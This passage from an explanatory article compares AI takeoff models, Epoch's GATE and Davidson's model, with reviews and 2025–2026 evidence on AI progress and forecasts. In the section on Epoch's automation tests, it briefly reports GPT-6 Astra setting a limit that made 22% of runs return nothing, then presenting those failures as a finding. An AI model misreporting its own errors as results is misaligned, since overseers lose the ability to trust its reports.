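With either number, AI has less influence on research than in Davidson's model. If AI already does all work and the stock of chips and other equipment is fixed, a return of 1.25 in the Full Takeoff Model leads to a software singularity, in which progress keeps speeding up. Under the same assumptions in GATE, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of digital workers, which raises output by a factor of about 1.6. If research spending rises in proportion to output, that increase eventually makes software only 1.2 times as efficient, or 1.8 times with the documentation's figure. Both are less than the original doubling, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

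Growth can still accelerate in GATE, but only if the world also builds more chips and other capital. Users can represent automated research by raising the exponent on spending, but the higher exponent applies from the start of the run instead of rising as AI takes over more of the work. GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level (4 orders of magnitude) by default. The method that Epoch attributes to Davidson would allow about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement.

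### A fifth of world output, immediately

According to the launch post, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, economic growth reaches 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3% a year. With median settings, GATE gives 2034 for AGI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of a later forecasting model. (The announcement also describes GATE as dividing research into tasks that AI can automate, which is true of Davidson's model but does not match the GATE paper.)

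In the default run, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch called this unrealistic and said one reason for such results is that AI in GATE can replace people even in physical work without robots or other new equipment.

Two of GATE's developers discussed the results that June in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), which puts the planner's AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. GATE's starting values for chips and for hardware and software research add up to about $300 billion a year, so the planner would spend about 80 times as much as the world did. The planner spends so much because workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide and AI could eventually do all of that work, so reaching full automation a few years sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

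Growth also accelerates well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho found that it can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, a common definition of "explosive" growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

Epoch had expected some of the results to be too extreme, so it built three optional add-ons to moderate them. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a company might if competitors can copy its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task. The third prevents people from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

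Potlogea and Ho turned on all three add-ons. They made the planner undervalue research by a factor of 10 and see a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The research add-on alone barely changed the planner's investment in 2025, but combining it with uncertainty reduced AI investment from 24% of output to about 15%. In these runs, AI still automates everything eventually, and the planner becomes certain of this as soon as automation passes 30%.

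Users can also cap automation below 100%. Epoch found that a high cap makes little difference to the model's results for the years before AI reaches it.

GATE omits some things that would make growth faster and others that would make it slower. It has no technological progress outside AI hardware and software, so AI never invents a better factory or a new drug. It also leaves out regulation, shortages of training data and new kinds of work for people.

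The size of the training runs could also be an obstacle. In the paper, Epoch cites research by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could start to severely limit training somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. Full automation in GATE needs a run of at least 1e34 effective FLOP. Even if software reached its limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, that run would take at least 1e30 physical FLOP, which is within that range.

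### Greenblatt's and Golub's reviews

Epoch published reviews by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Ben Golub, an economist. Greenblatt's review, *Comments from Ryan*, is based on about three hours of reading. He thought GATE did a better job than earlier models of showing how AI makes money and how that money pays for new chip factories, but he found it hard to tell what else it added to Davidson's model.

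He mainly objected that GATE in effect leaves out the possibility of AI that is faster or better than people at research. Such AI could improve algorithms much more quickly, and might find ways to build chip factories faster or to make chips without the existing supply chain. When he ran the playground's 95th-percentile scenario, takeoff was slower than in his own median forecast, and he suspected that no choice of settings could reproduce his views. He also noted that GATE allocates no computing power to research experiments, although he thought AI companies used more for experiments than for training or useful inference.

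Potlogea and Ho accept part of this. They say GATE cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually imagine it, with AI improving very rapidly while the economy changes little. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by more than 1,000% in the same year.

Greenblatt also complained that the simulation was slow, that one of his runs never finished, and that the settings were less intuitive than those on takeoffspeeds.com.

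Golub's review, also published by Epoch AI, was much more favourable. He expected GATE's treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark for economists, and praised its distinction between software and hardware improvements. He also liked that unautomated tasks and limits on computing hold back growth in the model.

He was less convinced by the fixed value of ρ. AI that starts out doing routine work for experienced professionals might later manage or replace them, so how much AI and human labor complement each other should change during the simulation. He also found accumulating "digital workers" a confusing idea, since companies accumulate chips and algorithms and can start or stop copies of a model whenever they like.

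Golub also asked for a clearer explanation of the trade-off between training and inference. In GATE, a larger model needs less computation to do a difficult task, yet AI companies generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest models. Both can be true if the larger model solves the problem in fewer steps, but the paper doesn't show this.

Golub considered the social planner a reasonable starting point because, in an economy with complete, competitive markets, private investors would make the same choices as the planner, except where research has effects on others that nobody pays for. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to study how policies would change the results. He also questioned the assumption that companies invest too little in research. Companies do not bear all the harm from the dangers AI creates, so slowing development might be good for society.

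### 23% growth in 2027

In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who host a podcast, put the probability of this at about one in a thousand. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), they point out that such growth would have to be an average across the whole economy, including cleaners in India and people who mine by hand in Africa. Even if AI could immediately do every job that people can do remotely, which Benzell puts at a quarter of all work, companies would have to automate nearly all of it within two years to get close to 20% growth. There would be no time to replace the world's physical equipment.

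Changing the settings made little difference. When Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic training requirement the playground allowed, growth still reached 10% in 2030. He thought a tool for exploring scenarios should also be able to show a future without a takeoff.

Benzell and Fradkin, like Golub, objected to the single value of ρ, which makes every pair of tasks equally easy to substitute for each other. Benzell argued that a few indispensable tasks could hold back the whole economy even if most tasks were easy to substitute. He therefore advised users to choose a more negative ρ than would fit the average pair of tasks.

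He also wanted users to set the saving rate themselves, and had told one of GATE's developers so a year earlier. Full automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change how much a country saves by running deficits. GATE has only one average household, so it cannot represent either effect. Benzell and Fradkin still thought the model was useful for getting technologists and economists to state their assumptions in terms the other side could criticise.

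Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is "extremely unlikely". Epoch AI warns in the documentation that GATE's outputs show what would follow from a set of assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. Epoch considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

Potlogea and Ho still came to think that AI could accelerate growth more easily than they had expected, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The first conclusion has better support, because growth accelerated even with all three add-ons and usually also with much more negative values of ρ. The second depends on why the planner invests so much more than investors ever have. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason, and allow that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. If so, the early growth is doubtful too, because it depends partly on that investment.

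They also point out that sceptics find GATE too aggressive while some AI researchers find it too conservative. The errors don't necessarily cancel out, since slow adoption and better-than-human research could affect different years by very different amounts. Their final position is more cautious than the default run. They argue that the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century should be put between 1% and 99%.

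## 2025 and 2026: both models compared with what happened

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed, and software accounts for most of the difference. According to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year, or 1 OOM. They attribute half of recent AI progress to more computation and half to better software, so each adds about half an OOM a year.

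| | Assumed in the model | Estimate for recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in the largest training run | 0.7 OOMs a year after wake-up, later 0.4 | About 1 OOM a year |
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | Doubles about every 7 months |
| Spending on the largest training run | Grows 2.6-fold a year after wake-up | Grows about 2.4-fold a year |
| AI investment in 2025 (GATE's default run) | About $25 trillion | About $0.3 trillion |

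The assumed rate for software follows from Davidson's growth rates for research effort and his return of 1.25. The 2.6-fold growth in spending combines his growth rates for world spending on computation and for the largest training run's share of it. For recent years, half an order of magnitude of extra computation is a factor of 3.2. If chips still improve at 28% a year, as in Davidson's data, spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

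Companies have therefore increased spending about as fast as Davidson expected them to after wake-up, but his default run has wake-up in about 2034.

The software figures are harder to compare. Davidson and Houlden count better data, fine-tuning and longer thinking as software, while Davidson's 2023 estimate came from efficiency in image recognition. Faster progress also doesn't prove that the returns to research are higher, because research effort may have grown by more than 20% a year. Davidson and Houlden's median for the returns is 1.2, almost the same as the 2023 figure of 1.25. Davidson also wrote in the 2023 report that software was already doubling roughly once a year, much faster than in his model.

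At this faster rate of 1 OOM a year, starting from 3e24 FLOP in mid-2022, effective compute would reach Davidson's threshold for 20% of tasks in about 2030 and his AGI training requirement in about 2034. The second date is ten years earlier than in his default run, even though this extrapolation assumes no help from AI. Growth may slow before then, since the largest training run cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

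GATE's default run was much further from actual investment in 2025. Even if spending had grown to ten times GATE's starting value of $0.3 trillion, it would be only about an eighth of what the planner invests that year. Nobody can check the run's 23% growth in 2027 until that year is over.

### A median of 2043 and the AI of 2026

Nobody can yet score Davidson's median date of 2043, but tests of current AI affect how plausible it is.

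METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task on which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

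The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

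AI does worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons may be much shorter in ordinary research as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Davidson's definition of AGI covers this kind of messy work, so METR's trend is stronger evidence about programming than about all cognitive tasks.

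There is also some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, the feedback at the centre of Davidson's model. In early November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold.

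Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is roughly right, it fits Kokotajlo's playground settings from January 2023 better than Davidson's. Kokotajlo's run had AI automating 32% of research tasks in 2026, which multiplies research effort by 1.5 to 3.2 under the formulas for automation with a ρ of −0.5. The match is loose because effort and progress are different quantities, but a run with wake-up in 2034 has no comparable effect so early.

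### Epoch's attempt to have AI rebuild GATE

Epoch has tested AI on its own work, including the GATE playground. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho asked the coding agent Claude Code to build a replica of the playground as good as the original. The agent had access to the GATE paper, the website and its documentation, and descriptions of the graphs and the range of each setting.

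Claude Code produced a working website, but many of its results differed greatly from GATE's. Growth in world output was far too low in the main scenario, and users could not compare two sets of assumptions side by side. Ho judged the website unusable. The hardest part was probably the optimisation behind the graphs, where small numerical problems can spoil a whole run.

Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. He expected time horizons to reach about one day by the end of 2026, and guessed that the replica would take a person several days. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November, which is more than three eight-hour working days, so one of his reasons for doubt has weakened.

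Epoch later expanded the experiment to other regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, but the follow-up gives no new result for the GATE replica. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the requirements. The paper still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

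In November 2026, Hong reported in the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a particular job.

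### Why nobody can see the 20% line

The 20% line is about what AI *could* readily automate. Revenue and adoption figures show only what organisations have already done, which may lag behind by years. To find out what organisations could profitably automate within a year, someone would have to try automating a representative sample of the world's work, including any necessary workflow changes, and check that there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing that work.

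Davidson also points out that new tasks appear over time, partly because of AI, and that whether AI can do a task depends on how much the result is allowed to cost.

In 2023, Davidson roughly estimated how much AI could automate from the size of the AI market, which analysts put at $10 billion to $100 billion. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them. This estimate may be too low, because AI can be worth more to its users than they pay for it, and because its use may lag behind its ability. Davidson does not seem to have published a newer estimate.

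Benchmarks suggest a much higher figure. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. Taken at face value, this result would put AI well past the 20% line. But Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI's economic effects were still muted, and argued that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because these are easy to grade.

Without a date for 20%, nobody can measure how much of takeoff has passed, and its full length will be known only once AI can do everything. The automation of AI research might give an earlier signal. In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, going from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research takes a median of 4.3 years, compared with 2.9 years for the whole economy. The period is longer for research possibly because research is easier to automate and so reaches 20% sooner.

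### Were Open Philanthropy's timelines too long?

With the same distribution of training requirements, Cotra's method would have put the median date for AGI at 2053, and Davidson's put it at 2043. Both dates now look late to many forecasters. Some people in the AI safety community have also asked whether Open Philanthropy was slow to take shorter timelines seriously. Davidson's draft came out two months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The most cynical view is that Open Philanthropy avoided publishing work that pointed to short timelines and an intelligence explosion until ChatGPT made such ideas respectable.

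Defenders reply that the model was much older than that. Someone who worked on its code recalls that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. The report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out. Another defender says that such reports usually took more than a year, including a slow final round of expert review. A large organisation could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and polished a suppressed report in two months.

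This answers the accusation of suppression well, but it doesn't show that 2043 was a sensible median, because that date depended heavily on the uncertain training requirement.

Open Philanthropy was not unusual in expecting slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with strong records on geopolitical events underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies. The comparison covers short-range forecasts, so it does not establish what anyone should have believed about the 2040s.

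### Davidson's later work on software

Davidson later worked at the research organisation Forethought, studying how AI might improve its own software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden then built a model to estimate how fast and how far software progress would go.

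The new model keeps effective compute, semi-endogenous growth and limits on how efficient software can become. It leaves out hardware research, spending and the wider economy, and in its main version it starts where the 2023 model was heading, with AI that can fully automate AI research. For concreteness, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The computing power for experiments stays constant, and each doubling of software efficiency changes the time that the next one takes:

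next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to software research, and p measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, after allowing for duplicated work and limited computing for experiments. As in the 2023 model, progress accelerates if r is above 1, but the acceleration can be small. For example, if r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

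Davidson and Houlden draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software can then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Chips contribute nothing in these runs, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the normal pace.

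The result depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce computing power. In the formula for research, more labour always helps, even if the number of chips never grows, but fixed inputs eventually cap the gain in the full 2023 model.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson shortened his timelines considerably in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. He also became moderately more confident that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research. AI had added more research labour than he expected from a given rise in ability. He saw only slight evidence that extra labour could overcome a shortage of computing power, because the shortage might start to limit progress only at several times today's pace. He concluded that it "could still go either way". The article does not revisit the dates he published in 2023.

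### The AI Futures Model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast AI progress with the AI Futures Model. Like Davidson's model, it includes effective compute and the feedback from AI to AI research. Its main milestones concern work inside AI companies, whereas Davidson measured automation across the whole economy. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

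They also used recent data on AI instead of Cotra's comparisons with the brain. The original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

They illustrate the last method with a calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The initial speed-up is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey put it at 4 times, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 times but probably underestimated it, because people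 who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Lifland and colleagues then shortened all their forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In November, they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, for which a company would give up all its human researchers, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Davidson's main Monte Carlo analysis had given a 10% chance of automating all cognitive tasks by mid-2029.

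The AI Futures Model had not predicted the speed-up either. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched this figure, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering the runs this way helps if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of error, but could not tell which had caused the forecast to miss the speed-up.
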